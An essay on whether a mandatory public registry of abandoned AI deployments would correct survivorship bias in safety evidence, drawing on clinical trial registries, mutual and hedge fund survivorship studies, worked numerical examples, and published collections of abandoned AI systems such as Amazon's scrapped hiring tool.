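# Would a mandatory registry of abandoned AI deployments correct survivorship bias in safety evidence?

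## Why abandoned AI systems matter to safety evidence

Most evidence about how safe AI systems are in everyday use comes from systems that are still running. Organisations also abandon AI systems, sometimes after years of work, and usually leave little for anyone to study. One possible remedy is a mandatory public registry of abandoned systems, like the registries medicine keeps for clinical trials. Whether it would help depends on what information is lost when a system stops and how well the medical registries have worked.

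Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a good example of the problem. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. From 2014 an Amazon team built software that scored job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected these faults but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. By the start of 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

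The inside account comes from five people who spoke anonymously, and Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, a paper on what AI systems leave behind in organisations after they stop, notes that the tool never had an independent audit and that Amazon has disclosed no post-mortem. Neither Dastin nor Frimpong can say how many applicants the tool scored or how much the scores influenced recruiters. The reason Amazon stopped is also somewhat unclear. Frimpong attributes it to a gender bias that Amazon could not reliably fix, but Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random. Someone considering building a similar tool would want to know which of these failures led Amazon to end the project.

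Dastin's article also quotes the chief executive of HireVue, which analyses job candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews and counts Unilever and Hilton among its customers. He describes how automation helps firms recruit more widely. The article therefore had a named executive speaking for a product still on sale, while its account of the abandoned one came from five anonymous sources.

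### The main terms

*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that lasted. A person who judged AI hiring tools in 2018 by the products then on the market would have missed Amazon's abandoned tool, and would probably have thought too well of such tools. The error occurs only when how well a system works is linked to whether it survives. If companies dropped AI systems only when money ran out, regardless of how well the systems worked, the survivors would be a smaller but still fair sample.

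*Deployment evidence* means observations of how an AI system performs and what harm it does in real use, including pilots. It includes a hospital's log of the cases a diagnostic program missed during a pilot, but not the program's score on a laboratory test.

*Abandonment* is an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, for any reason and at any stage, as when Amazon disbanded its team. A *withdrawn system* is one abandoned after it entered use, and a *cancelled system* is one abandoned before. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of government systems that officials paused or gave up, describes an example of each. The German state of Baden-Württemberg piloted a predictive policing program called PRECOBS for four years and then dropped it. That system was withdrawn, because a pilot counts as use. New Zealand's government decided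 not to go ahead with a model for predicting which children were at risk of abuse or neglect, so that system was cancelled.

The distinction between withdrawn and cancelled systems matters because a withdrawn system has produced deployment evidence that somebody could publish, while a cancelled one has produced only plans and test results. Organisations can also dispute which category a system belongs in. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", which would make it a cancelled system. But the company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, and doing so while filling jobs seems like use. If the law required results only from withdrawn systems, a company in Amazon's position would have an obvious motive to call its system cancelled.

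Two more terms come from medicine. *Publication bias* is the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. For example, a drug company might run three trials and publish only the one that went well. This closely resembles survivorship bias, but it applies to studies instead of systems. *Outcome switching* means reporting different measures of success from those fixed in advance, without saying so. A company might announce that it will judge a customer-service chatbot by the number of complaints, then report only how quickly it replied. *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals* (Wayant, Scheckel and colleagues, 2017) sorts the serious cases in trials into five kinds. Researchers may demote a main measure to a secondary one, omit it, add a new one without saying so, promote a secondary measure to a main one, or change when they take the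 measurement. Publishing every study would eliminate publication bias but would not prevent outcome switching.

### Who relies on deployment evidence

Buyers are the most obvious users of safety evidence. A police force or hospital choosing a product asks how it has performed elsewhere to predict how it will perform for them. The seller will supply references from satisfied customers, but is unlikely to include a customer who stopped using the product after six months.

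Regulators use the same evidence to decide which applications cause enough harm to need rules, and how strict those rules should be. Insurers price cover from the frequency and cost of past losses. A system that its owner pulled after an alarming pilot may never have led to a claim, so an insurer who looks only at claims will miss it. Developers argue that because systems of this sort have run for years with few serious incidents, the next one is likely to be safe too. That argument seems the most vulnerable to survivorship bias, because the developer picks the cases and is often the only party who knows about the ones left out.

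In medicine, too, practice changes in response to a body of studies and rarely because of a single trial, as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of leading journals, pointed out in 2004. When a sponsor hides some of the trials, the committee wrote in *Clinical Trial Registration*, those trials cannot inform patients, doctors, other researchers, or the experts who write treatment guidelines and decide what health insurance covers.

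### How medicine came to build registries

A clinical trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group to find out what the treatment does. A trial registry is a public list in which researchers enter such trials. It is useful because of *prospective registration*, which means entry before the outcome is known and, for a trial, before the first participant joins. Researchers therefore can't leave a trial off the list because its results were disappointing. If the results never appear, outsiders can see from the entry that they are missing and ask about them.

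Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, traces calls for clinical trial registries back to at least 1974, and Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, finds the first mention of one covering all of medicine in a 1977 letter to a journal. The best early argument came from Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, who compared published trials of ovarian cancer treatments with trials that researchers had registered before knowing the results. As Dickersin and Chalmers (2010) recount in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, the published trials taken together showed a statistically significant difference between treatments, but the registered trials did not. Simes concluded that medicine needed an international registry. The United States passed a registration law in 1997, for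 trials of drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases, and opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. But in 2004 Turner described registries as uncoordinated and often voluntary, with legal requirements that were hard to enforce where they existed.

On 2 June 2004 the state of New York sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. Doctors were prescribing it to children and teenagers, although US regulators had approved it only for adults. According to the New York Attorney General's complaint, the company had run three placebo-controlled trials in young people with depression and published one. In the two unpublished trials the drug did no better than a placebo. The published trial had two primary and five secondary measures of success, all fixed beforehand. The drug failed on both primary measures and two of the secondary ones, but did better than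 placebo on the other three and on a measure that the company added to the analysis. A memo to the company's sales staff described the drug's efficacy in adolescents as "REMARKABLE", and letters to doctors who asked about the drug left out the four measures on which it had failed. The case involved both publication bias and something very close to outcome switching.

GlaxoSmithKline called the accusations unfounded and settled for $2.5 million that August, saying it wanted to avoid the cost of a defence. But the weakness of the trials was hardly in doubt, since the complaint quotes the company's own admission to drug regulators that the three studies did not provide strong evidence that the drug worked in these patients. Regulators had received the trial reports from 2002 onwards, but prescribing doctors had not. Similarly, a confidential report on an AI system may help a government agency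 and still leave every buyer uninformed. CMAJ (2004), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported that the settlement obliged the company to keep an online registry of its trials for ten years. The registry's summaries had to include changes of method made midway and trials that the company ended early. Listing the trials that ended early is about as close as medicine comes to keeping a record of abandonment.

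In September 2004, the journal editors announced that their 11 journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it at or before the start of enrolment. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. Each entry had to state the treatment, the comparison, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary measures, the target number of participants, the key dates and the source of funding. Such an entry is an *existence entry*, which shows that somebody started a trial but does not give the results. The editors described registration as only part of the means to full transparency.

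In 2007, Congress passed a law that widened the range of clinical trials sponsors had to register, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*, ClinicalTrials.gov's chronology of the site. For certain trials, the law also created a *results-reporting mandate*, a legal duty to publish a summary of results by a deadline, whatever they show. Sponsors who ignored it risked fines and the loss of federal research grants.

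The editors' rule and the 2007 law enforced registration in different ways, and only the law has a clear counterpart in AI. Journal editors could require registration because researchers need to publish in journals. A company that deploys a hiring tool does not need to publish anything about it, so the pressure to register would have to come from someone else, probably a legislature or large customers who refuse to buy unregistered systems.

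### The proposal, and who has come near it

Under an AI version of the full medical scheme, an organisation would enter its system in a public registry before anyone knew how well it would work, and state how it would judge success. If the organisation later abandoned the system, it would have to add a *withdrawal entry* saying when and why it stopped the system, and what the results were. An organisation that failed to add this entry would face a penalty.

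Redden and colleagues have argued for part of this. They found 61 government systems that officials had paused or cancelled, which took a lot of work because few governments list the systems they use. They recommended that every level of government contribute to public registers of algorithmic systems. The registers would cover all government systems, including those still running, but not the private sector. They also want any agency that plans a new system to explain publicly how it is dealing with the failures of earlier ones.

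Frimpong proposes a decommissioning protocol to prevent what the paper calls "silent abandonment". The protocol is a checklist of evidence that an organisation should assemble when it shuts a system down. Frimpong also suggests that regulators consider requiring a withdrawal report for high-stakes AI in both the public and private sectors.

Each proposal has the part that the other lacks. A register of government systems in use may have no place to record what happened when a system's use ended. A report due only at the end has a worse weakness, because an organisation can skip it without outsiders noticing. If Amazon had owed the public a report in 2017 and had not written one, nobody outside the company would have known to ask for it, since nobody outside knew that the tool existed. A registry of abandoned systems would therefore have to list systems while they are still in use.

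AI deployments are also usually harder to define as registry entries than clinical trials. A trial begins when its first participant enrols, and its boundaries are reasonably clear. Amazon's project consisted of 500 models, which engineers edited during the project and recruiters consulted to an uncertain extent. It is not obvious whether the project should count as one entry or 500, or when Amazon should have registered it.

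### Three aims a record could serve

People who ask for a record of abandoned systems may want quite different things from it.

Some want to correct estimates of how often systems of a given kind fail or do harm by including the abandoned ones. For this purpose, a short entry for every system is more useful than a detailed file on one in ten, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many systems there were. The entry for Amazon's tool would be a line or two.

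Learning from failures depends more on detailed accounts than on a complete record. An engineer planning a new hiring tool would want to know why correcting for the word "women's" was not enough, and what was wrong with the underlying data. A dozen candid accounts could teach that engineer a lot even if a thousand other failures went unrecorded. Much of the work of Redden and colleagues aims to show officials the pitfalls before they buy.

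The third aim is to hold organisations to account. For this, the record needs names, dates and a way for people to find out whether a system affected them. An applicant Amazon turned down in 2016 might well want to know whether the software had scored their résumé. Dastin reports that critics, including Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, acknowledged that suing over automated hiring would be hard because candidates might never learn that an employer was using it.

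These aims can conflict. Frimpong concedes that organisations following the protocol would record the evidence others are most likely to use against them, and thinks the protocol would need outside enforcement and some legal protection for those who report in good faith. Without that protection, an organisation that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to give "change of priorities" as its reason for stopping. Such an entry is enough for counting abandoned systems, but the engineer would learn nothing from it and the rejected applicant very little.

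## How missing failures distort an estimate of harm, with numbers

A count of abandoned systems is not enough to estimate how harmful that kind of system is. A researcher also needs to know how the abandoned systems performed, or at least how badly they could have performed. An invented example shows how much this matters.

Suppose 100 hospitals each start using an AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. In 70 hospitals the system makes 1 serious error per 1,000 decisions, and in the other 30 it makes 10. Over the next few years, hospitals keep 90% of the low-error systems but only 30% of the high-error ones, so 63 low-error and 9 high-error systems are still running. A researcher who studies those 72 systems will find an average of (63 × 1 + 9 × 10) / 72, or 2.13 errors per 1,000 decisions. The average for all 100 was 3.7, so the researcher's figure is 43% too low, even if every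 hospital measured and reported its errors accurately.

The 28 systems that hospitals stopped are all withdrawn systems, since cancelled ones have no error rate to include.

### The formula

Let h be a system's harm rate, measured here in serious errors per 1,000 decisions. Let s(h), or s for short, be the chance that a system with that harm rate is still running when the researcher looks. In the example, s is 0.9 when h is 1, and 0.3 when h is 10. E[ ] means the average over all the systems anyone started, so E[h] is 3.7, and E[s], the share still running, is 0.72.

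The researcher sees a system only if it has survived, so each system counts in proportion to its chance of surviving:

average among survivors = E[h × s] / E[s]

The covariance of h and s, written Cov(h, s), equals E[h × s] − E[h] × E[s]. It is negative when more harmful systems are less likely to survive, and positive when they are more likely to. Replacing E[h × s] with E[h] × E[s] + Cov(h, s), and then dividing by E[s], gives

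average among survivors = E[h] + Cov(h, s) / E[s]

The last term is the survivorship bias. In the example, E[h × s] is 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 10 × 0.3, which is 1.53. Subtracting 3.7 × 0.72 leaves a covariance of −1.134, and dividing that by 0.72 gives a bias of −1.575. Adding the bias to 3.7 gives 2.125, which is the researcher's figure before rounding.

The bias is zero if hospitals stop systems for reasons unrelated to harm. If a supplier's bankruptcy removed 20% of each group, 56 low-error and 24 high-error systems would remain, and their average would still be 3.7. The bias can also reverse if a budget cut first removes the most accurate systems, which might be expensive because a nurse checks every output. If only 30% of the low-error systems survived and 90% of the high-error ones did, the survivors would average 6.06 and make the technology look much worse than it was. Which pattern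 fits AI depends on why organisations abandon systems.

A high rate of abandonment does not necessarily mean a large bias, because the bias depends on how much more likely one group is to survive than the other. If the chances of survival in the original example were 45% and 15% instead of 90% and 30%, only 36 systems would be left, but they would still average 2.13.

Survivorship bias can remain even when organisations give harmless-sounding reasons for stopping. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens (2011) studied why bond funds disappear and found that returns had very little influence, while a fund's size, its expenses and the flow of investors' money mattered more. They still found a significant survivorship bias in returns, perhaps because high expenses both reduce returns and drive investors away. Similarly, a hospital might drop a system because it took up too much staff time, when the staff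 were spending that time correcting its errors.

Comparing similar deployments removes only part of the bias. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on how selection distorts ranking and decision systems, splits the average among survivors into the average for everyone, the effect of a changed mix of groups, and the effect of selection within each group. The paper applies this to prediction errors, but the algebra is the same for harm rates. A researcher who compares children's hospitals only with other children's hospitals removes the effect of a changed mix. But if children's hospitals dropped their worst systems first, their average harm rate will still be too low.

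### What registries of different quality would recover

Now suppose the hospitals had to enter their systems in a registry. The table gives the estimate a researcher would get by combining the 72 running systems with various registries. The correct answer is 3.7 in every case. The ranges assume that a withdrawn system with no published results made between 0 and 20 serious errors per 1,000 decisions.

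| What the registry holds on withdrawn systems | Estimated errors per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.13 |
| Results for the 7 low-error systems only | 2.03 |
| Results for the 7 low-error systems and 7 of the 21 high-error ones | 2.67 |
| Results for all 28 | 3.7 |
| Existence entries for all 28, with no results | 1.53 to 7.13 |
| Existence entries for all 28, with results for 14 | 2.30 to 5.10 |

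A registry with half of the results closes only about a third of the gap, because the hospitals with the worst results did not report. If only the hospitals with good results report, the estimate is worse than with no registry at all. This is plausible under a voluntary scheme, since a hospital that stopped using an accurate system for lack of money has little reason to hide its results.

Registry entries that record a system's existence but not its results produce a range instead of a single figure. The bottom of the range assumes that all 28 withdrawn systems made no errors, and the top assumes that they all made 20 per 1,000 decisions. The width of the range is the share of systems without results multiplied by the gap between the two assumed error rates, or 0.28 × 20 = 5.6. A regulator who would act only if the average exceeded 10 needs no more data, but one whose limit is 3 has learned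 almost nothing, since the range even includes the survivors' misleading 2.13.

The ceiling of 20 is also a disputable assumption. If the researcher allowed that a withdrawn system might have got every decision wrong, the top of the range would be about 282. Researchers have had this argument about real data from hedge funds, which are private investment funds with few duties to publish anything. When a hedge fund stops reporting, its return for the next month is unknown. *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds* (Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova, 2014) recounts that an earlier paper tried 0%, −50% and −100% for the missing return, and that two practitioners called the −50% figure "outrageous".

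To get a single figure, a researcher can assume that the hospitals that did not report resemble those that did. The 14 withdrawn systems with results average 5.5 errors, and using 5.5 for the 14 without results gives an overall estimate of 3.07. This is closer to the true average of 3.7 than the 2.67 the researcher gets by ignoring the missing systems, but it is still too low because all 14 missing systems had high error counts.

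The size of the bias equals the share of systems that hospitals stopped, multiplied by the difference between the average error rates of stopped and surviving systems. In the example, that is 0.28 × (7.75 − 2.125), which is again 1.575. Existence entries provide the share, but calculating the difference requires published results. A researcher who had results for 14 withdrawn systems but no existence entries would arrive at 2.67 and could not know that another 14 were missing.

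### Systems that stop early, and which systems to count

The figure of 3.7 gives every system the same weight, but hospitals tend to stop bad systems early, before they have made many decisions. Suppose each running system has made 100,000 decisions and each withdrawn one only 10,000. The 100 systems would have made 7.48 million decisions and 17,470 serious errors, or 2.34 errors per 1,000 decisions. With complete records, both figures are correct, since 2.34 is the rate that patients experienced and 3.7 is the average rate for a hospital picking one of these systems at random.

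Luck also matters more when a trial covers few decisions. Say a hospital tries out a system that makes 1 serious error per 1,000 decisions in the long run. The trial lasts 1,000 decisions, and the hospital will stop using the system if it makes three or more serious errors. About 8% of such systems would fail by chance, and their withdrawal entries would show at least 3 errors per 1,000 decisions. Systems that were lucky in the trial stay in use, and their error rates move back toward 1 per 1,000 over time. So a complete registry could make systems of this kind look more harmful than they are.

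Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, found this effect in mutual funds. A fund's expected average return equals its manager's true skill plus the covariance between 1/T and the fund's total luck, where T is the number of months the fund lasts. Unlucky funds close sooner, so 1/T is large when luck is bad. This makes the covariance negative, so the average fund's return understates its manager's skill. For error rates, the covariance is positive because bad luck means more errors.

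Linnainmaa compares this with a puzzle about families who keep having children until they have a boy. The population still has equal numbers of boys and girls, but the average share of girls within a family is only 31%. The stopping rule skews the average across families without changing the population totals. For AI systems, dividing total errors by total decisions largely avoids the problem, but it gives the most weight to the systems that ran longest. Either way, the researcher needs to know how many decisions each system made, so a withdrawal entry that gives only an error rate is not enough.

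Using 2,599 US funds that started from 1984 onwards, Linnainmaa estimated that managers' true average performance, after adjusting for market risk, was 0.05% a year. The average calculated from the complete records was −0.71%. The records understated the managers' skill, but they were accurate for an investor who had put equal sums into every fund, because that investor bore the losses of the unlucky funds.

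Which systems belong in the average also depends on the question. A patient who wants to know the risk from systems now in use should look only at survivors, and for that purpose 2.13 is unbiased. A hospital about to install a new system can't know whether that system will survive or be withdrawn, so it needs the figure for every system that hospitals started using. A developer also needs that figure to argue that the next system will be safe because earlier ones were. But if the withdrawn systems ran on software that nobody sells any more, their failures may be weak evidence about the products a hospital could buy today.

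### What mutual fund records revealed

The closest case in which researchers have measured survivorship bias is investment funds. Companies that sold fund data often left out funds that had closed. One Morningstar product, for example, gave returns going back to 1976, but only for funds that still existed at the end of the period. To measure the bias, researchers had to find the returns of the closed funds.

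Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured survivorship bias by listing funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following all of them. This resembles prospective registration, since the researchers fixed the list before looking at how the funds did. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors had received. Surviving funds trailed their benchmark by 0.13% a year, while those that did not survive trailed it by 2.88%. The researchers estimated the survivorship bias at about 0.9 percentage points a year.

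*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers monthly returns for 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The dead funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The bias from leaving them out grew with the length of the period studied, from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to 0.37 in five-year samples and about 1 in samples longer than 15 years. This seems to be because companies close funds after several bad years instead of one, so a short sample still includes many weak funds that would later close, while a long one has lost most of them. If organisations are similarly slow to give up on AI systems, evidence covering the past decade will be more biased than evidence from last year.

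Performance also varied with the reason a fund left the data. Funds that their owners liquidated had done worst, trailing similar funds by 0.45% a month, while funds that merged had trailed by 0.19%. The 36 funds that left involuntarily had done about as well as their peers, as the formula predicts when survival doesn't depend on performance.

Other estimates are of a similar size. Carhart (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, cites one of 1.4 percentage points a year and another of 0.8. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund management company Dimensional, found that counting only the surviving funds overstated the median fund's performance by 0.6 points for 1991 to 2020. The average fund trails its benchmark by only about 0.7 points a year, so leaving out the dead funds can make managers appear to beat the market when they actually lose to it.

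Mutual fund data also provide a real example of entries that record existence but not results. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, examined a database with the words "Survivor Bias Free" in its name. It listed every fund, but of 154 small funds that existed at the end of 1976, 51 had no monthly returns, and 50 of those had merged or closed. Researchers who used the monthly returns therefore dropped dead funds without realising it.

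Because the database listed even the funds with incomplete returns, Elton and colleagues could estimate how much leaving them out distorted the results. Of all 342 funds, 125 had died, but only 66 of the 281 with complete returns had. Assuming that dead funds of any size had done as badly as the large dead ones, they found an average of −0.77% for the funds with complete returns and −1.13% for all of them. The difference of 0.36 points was about 40% of the bias they had found when dead funds were missing altogether. They also suggested avoiding the problem by studying only funds that started with more than $15 million, since nearly all of those had complete returns. This creates no bias because a fund's size is known before its performance is, but the conclusions then apply only to larger funds. The same would be true of an AI registry that covered only large deployments.

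Even the best of these records had gaps. Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of their dead funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source. They concluded that their estimate of the bias was probably too low. Fund returns are also much easier to compare than AI errors, because a 5% loss means the same thing in any fund, while two hospitals may disagree about what counts as a serious error.

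### Hedge funds and voluntary reporting

Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases and can stop at any time. Hodder and colleagues combined six of these databases and found that 14.55% of funds stopped reporting each year. Nearly three quarters of those gave no reason or an uninformative one, such as "requested by manager".

To find out how hedge funds performed after they stopped reporting, Hodder and colleagues used funds of funds, which invest in hedge funds and publish their own returns. They estimated which hedge funds each one held. When one of those hedge funds stopped reporting, they estimated its missing return from the part of the fund of funds' return that its other holdings did not explain. Across all the funds that left, the return in the first unreported month was not significantly different from that of funds still reporting. But among funds that had been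 doing poorly, those that gave no clear reason for leaving lost an average of 5.97% in that month, while those that said they were liquidating lost 0.59%. It would therefore be too generous to assume that a hospital that leaves the reason blank had average results.

Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2009), in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, checked five voluntary databases against the quarterly disclosures that US law requires from firms managing more than $100 million in listed shares and similar securities. After firms stopped reporting to the databases, the monthly returns on their holdings fell by 0.28 percentage points. This is probably an underestimate, because a firm that loses enough money can fall below the $100 million threshold and drop out of the compulsory filings too. Returns also fell by 0.73 percentage points after firms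 began reporting, which means that firms had waited for a good run before they joined. A voluntary AI registry could likewise be biased at both entry and exit if organisations entered only the systems that had already gone well.

In *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*, Liang (2000) cites estimates of the overall bias in hedge fund data from 0.16% to 3% a year, and suspects that differences between databases partly explain the range. *Fund liquidation, self-selection and look-ahead bias in the hedge fund industry* (2004), a study of whether good performance lasts, found that closures and voluntary exits together could inflate expected returns by as much as 8% a year.

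Researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. Hedge funds may stop reporting because they are failing and embarrassed, or because they are so successful that they have all the investors they want. Grecu, Malkiel and Saha (2006) found that returns were significantly worse at the end of funds' reporting lives, which supports the first explanation. Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013), in *Out of the Dark*, found that funds that reported did significantly better than funds that never had. But Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger*, found the opposite among large funds between 2013 and 2016. Those that reported to at least one voluntary database returned 10% over the period, while those that reported to none returned 29%. Both results may be right, since they cover different years and kinds of fund.

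Barth and colleagues could make their comparison only because large US hedge funds must report their returns to the regulator, whether or not they want investors to see them. They could not have learned from the voluntary databases alone that the better funds were missing.

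## What is known about AI systems that were abandoned

Researchers have collected cases of abandoned AI systems by hand, from news reports, court papers, experts' recollections and practitioners willing to answer a questionnaire. They have no compulsory returns like those that large hedge funds file. The collections mostly record why organisations stopped their systems, not how much harm the systems did, so researchers cannot use them directly in the bias formula. The reasons are still useful, because the bias depends on whether organisations drop harmful systems more readily than harmless ones.

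### Cases that became public

Redden and colleagues found their 61 government systems by asking researchers and civil society groups in several countries for examples and by searching news coverage, government documents and organisations' websites. They finished this work in September 2020. They accept that the list may be incomplete, and part of their aim was to see how much an outsider could easily find.

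Of the 61 entries, 40 were systems that officials had withdrawn, 31 after putting them into use and 9 after a pilot. Another 3 were still in development. The remaining 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. A city that bans a technology it has never bought has not abandoned a system, so these entries inflate the count of abandoned systems. But Redden and colleagues point out that police in some of those places may already have tried facial recognition through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI. If so, some of the bans ended unrecorded use.

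The list is also uneven across regions and sectors. North America accounts for 33 of the systems and policing and law for 32, while health accounts for only one. Health services probably abandon AI more often than this suggests, but a hospital's scheduling tool is much less likely than police cameras to attract a protest.

Redden and colleagues also counted the reasons behind each decision. A system could have several.

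| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
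| Other | 5 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |

These total 147 reasons, about 2.4 per system. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city ordinances banning facial recognition or predictive policing, so lawsuits and formal complaints make up only about half of that row.

Systems were most often abandoned because of doubt about whether they worked, and it is hard to infer from that how much harm they did. Automated systems for finding overpaid welfare benefits in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people, so their errors were themselves harmful. A staff training tool could be equally ineffective but do little harm beyond wasting staff time.

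Many of the systems had run for years. Australia's Robodebt benefits system lasted nearly four years, and the Los Angeles police used the PredPol program from 2009 to 2020. Of the 31 systems that officials stopped after deploying them, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Reporters and courts need time to act, and Redden and colleagues found that the public often learned that a system existed only from the press. A list compiled from public sources therefore over-represents systems that lasted long enough to be noticed, so it has its own survivorship bias.

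Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied campaigns to get rid of algorithms. They count a decision as abandonment only if the owner acted because of actual or potential harm. They started with cases they knew from research, then went through every report posted before 2024 in three databases of AI incidents. They also consulted experts and searched for cases outside the US and Europe. They chose 40 algorithms from the results. The owners had abandoned 24 of them and were still using the other 16.

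This collection is unusual because it includes systems that survived. Johnson and colleagues chose cases to cover different fields, preferred those with the most public documentation among similar cases, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. That is a sensible way to learn how campaigns work, but it means that 24 out of 40 can't be read as their success rate.

Their account has six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Somebody first discovers a problem, and critics then gather evidence to diagnose it. They publicise their findings and engage with the owner, who may ignore or try to discredit them. Eventually the owner decides what to do, and if the campaign succeeds, the system is dead. The phases can repeat or occur out of order.

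One of their examples is an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm cut many people's hours severely. One recipient wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessments, and nobody in the state could explain why that recipient's hours had fallen. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after lawyers and journalists took up the cause and a court ruled the algorithm invalid.

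The process starts with discovery, so it doesn't cover systems that outsiders never discovered. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some owners abandoned systems for reasons that never appeared in public sources, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections.

The largest set of cases comes from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which counts abandonment for any reason. It uses the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Johnson and colleagues searched the same database and two others, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources.

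In October 2025 the repository had 2,109 entries. Chappidi and Singh searched the field that describes how the organisation responded, looking for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 matches. They removed 52 because AI was not really involved, or because the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them after deployment.

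These 91 cases make up 4.3% of the entries, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often organisations abandon AI systems that cause trouble. The search would have missed a system that an organisation quietly stopped using a year after the news coverage if nobody updated the entry.

The exclusions include systems that were only partly shut down. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, the video interview company in Dastin's article about Amazon, removed facial analysis from its screening product and kept the rest. A researcher who looked only at HireVue's current product would miss any problems with the removed feature, even though the product survived.

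### What practitioners reported

Chappidi and Singh knew that an incident database would mostly contain systems mature enough to make the news, so they also surveyed people who work on AI. They recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn and mailing lists, and had 28 responses after removing 8 from people without relevant roles. These practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, 23 that they thought had justifiably gone ahead, and 5 that went ahead but that they thought should have been abandoned.

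Only one of the 12 abandoned projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had reached deployment. Two others ended while developers were retraining the model. The remaining nine ended earlier, while teams were defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model.

Chappidi and Singh had already sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories, based on their reading of about 160 sources. The next table compares the two groups of cases. Organisations often had more than one reason. The table gives ranges where the totals in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its summary table.

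| Category | Examples | Incident repository (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Public backlash, objections from employees | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law, fear of liability | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | Too little data, poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
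| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, weak support from leaders | 3–10 | 8 |
| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise | 4 | 6 |

In the repository, 89% of the cases involved ethical concerns and 4% involved a shortage of resources, compared with 25% and 50% in the survey. The survey percentages are very rough because it covered only 12 projects, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

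The sources differ mainly because each covers a different part of the abandoned population. A system usually enters an incident database because it has reached the public and somebody has accused it of doing harm. A project that runs out of data in its third month has harmed nobody, and only the people who worked on it know it existed.

Two of the cases show that the same flaw can appear in either group. One survey respondent's team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels, but had no dependable record of which vessels were offenders, and gave up while still defining the problem. In the repository case, the developers of a system for predicting criminality also could not measure what they wanted to predict, but they dropped the system only after building it.

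The sources would probably differ even about the same system, because outsiders can rarely see an organisation's budget or internal arguments. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of producing misinformation, a Stanford spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of running it.

The size of the bias depends on which source is typical. If the repository is, organisations drop systems mostly because of harm, and the surviving systems look considerably safer than the whole group. The link between harm and abandonment would be much weaker if the survey were typical, but it would not disappear, because poor performance is one of the most common development problems and a system that performs badly can hurt people. However, most of the survey's projects were cancelled systems, which have no harm rate to average. The repository is probably the better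 guide to withdrawn systems, although it omits those that organisations withdrew without any public complaint.

The five projects that went ahead against a practitioner's judgement included a tool for detecting disease outbreaks and another for extracting details from leases. The respondent who worked on the lease tool had warned the client that it might make things up, but the client wanted to try an AI solution first. If organisations often keep systems that their own staff think are poor, more poor systems survive than would under careful management, and survivorship bias is smaller. None of the five respondents cited ethical concerns, though, so these systems were not necessarily harmful.

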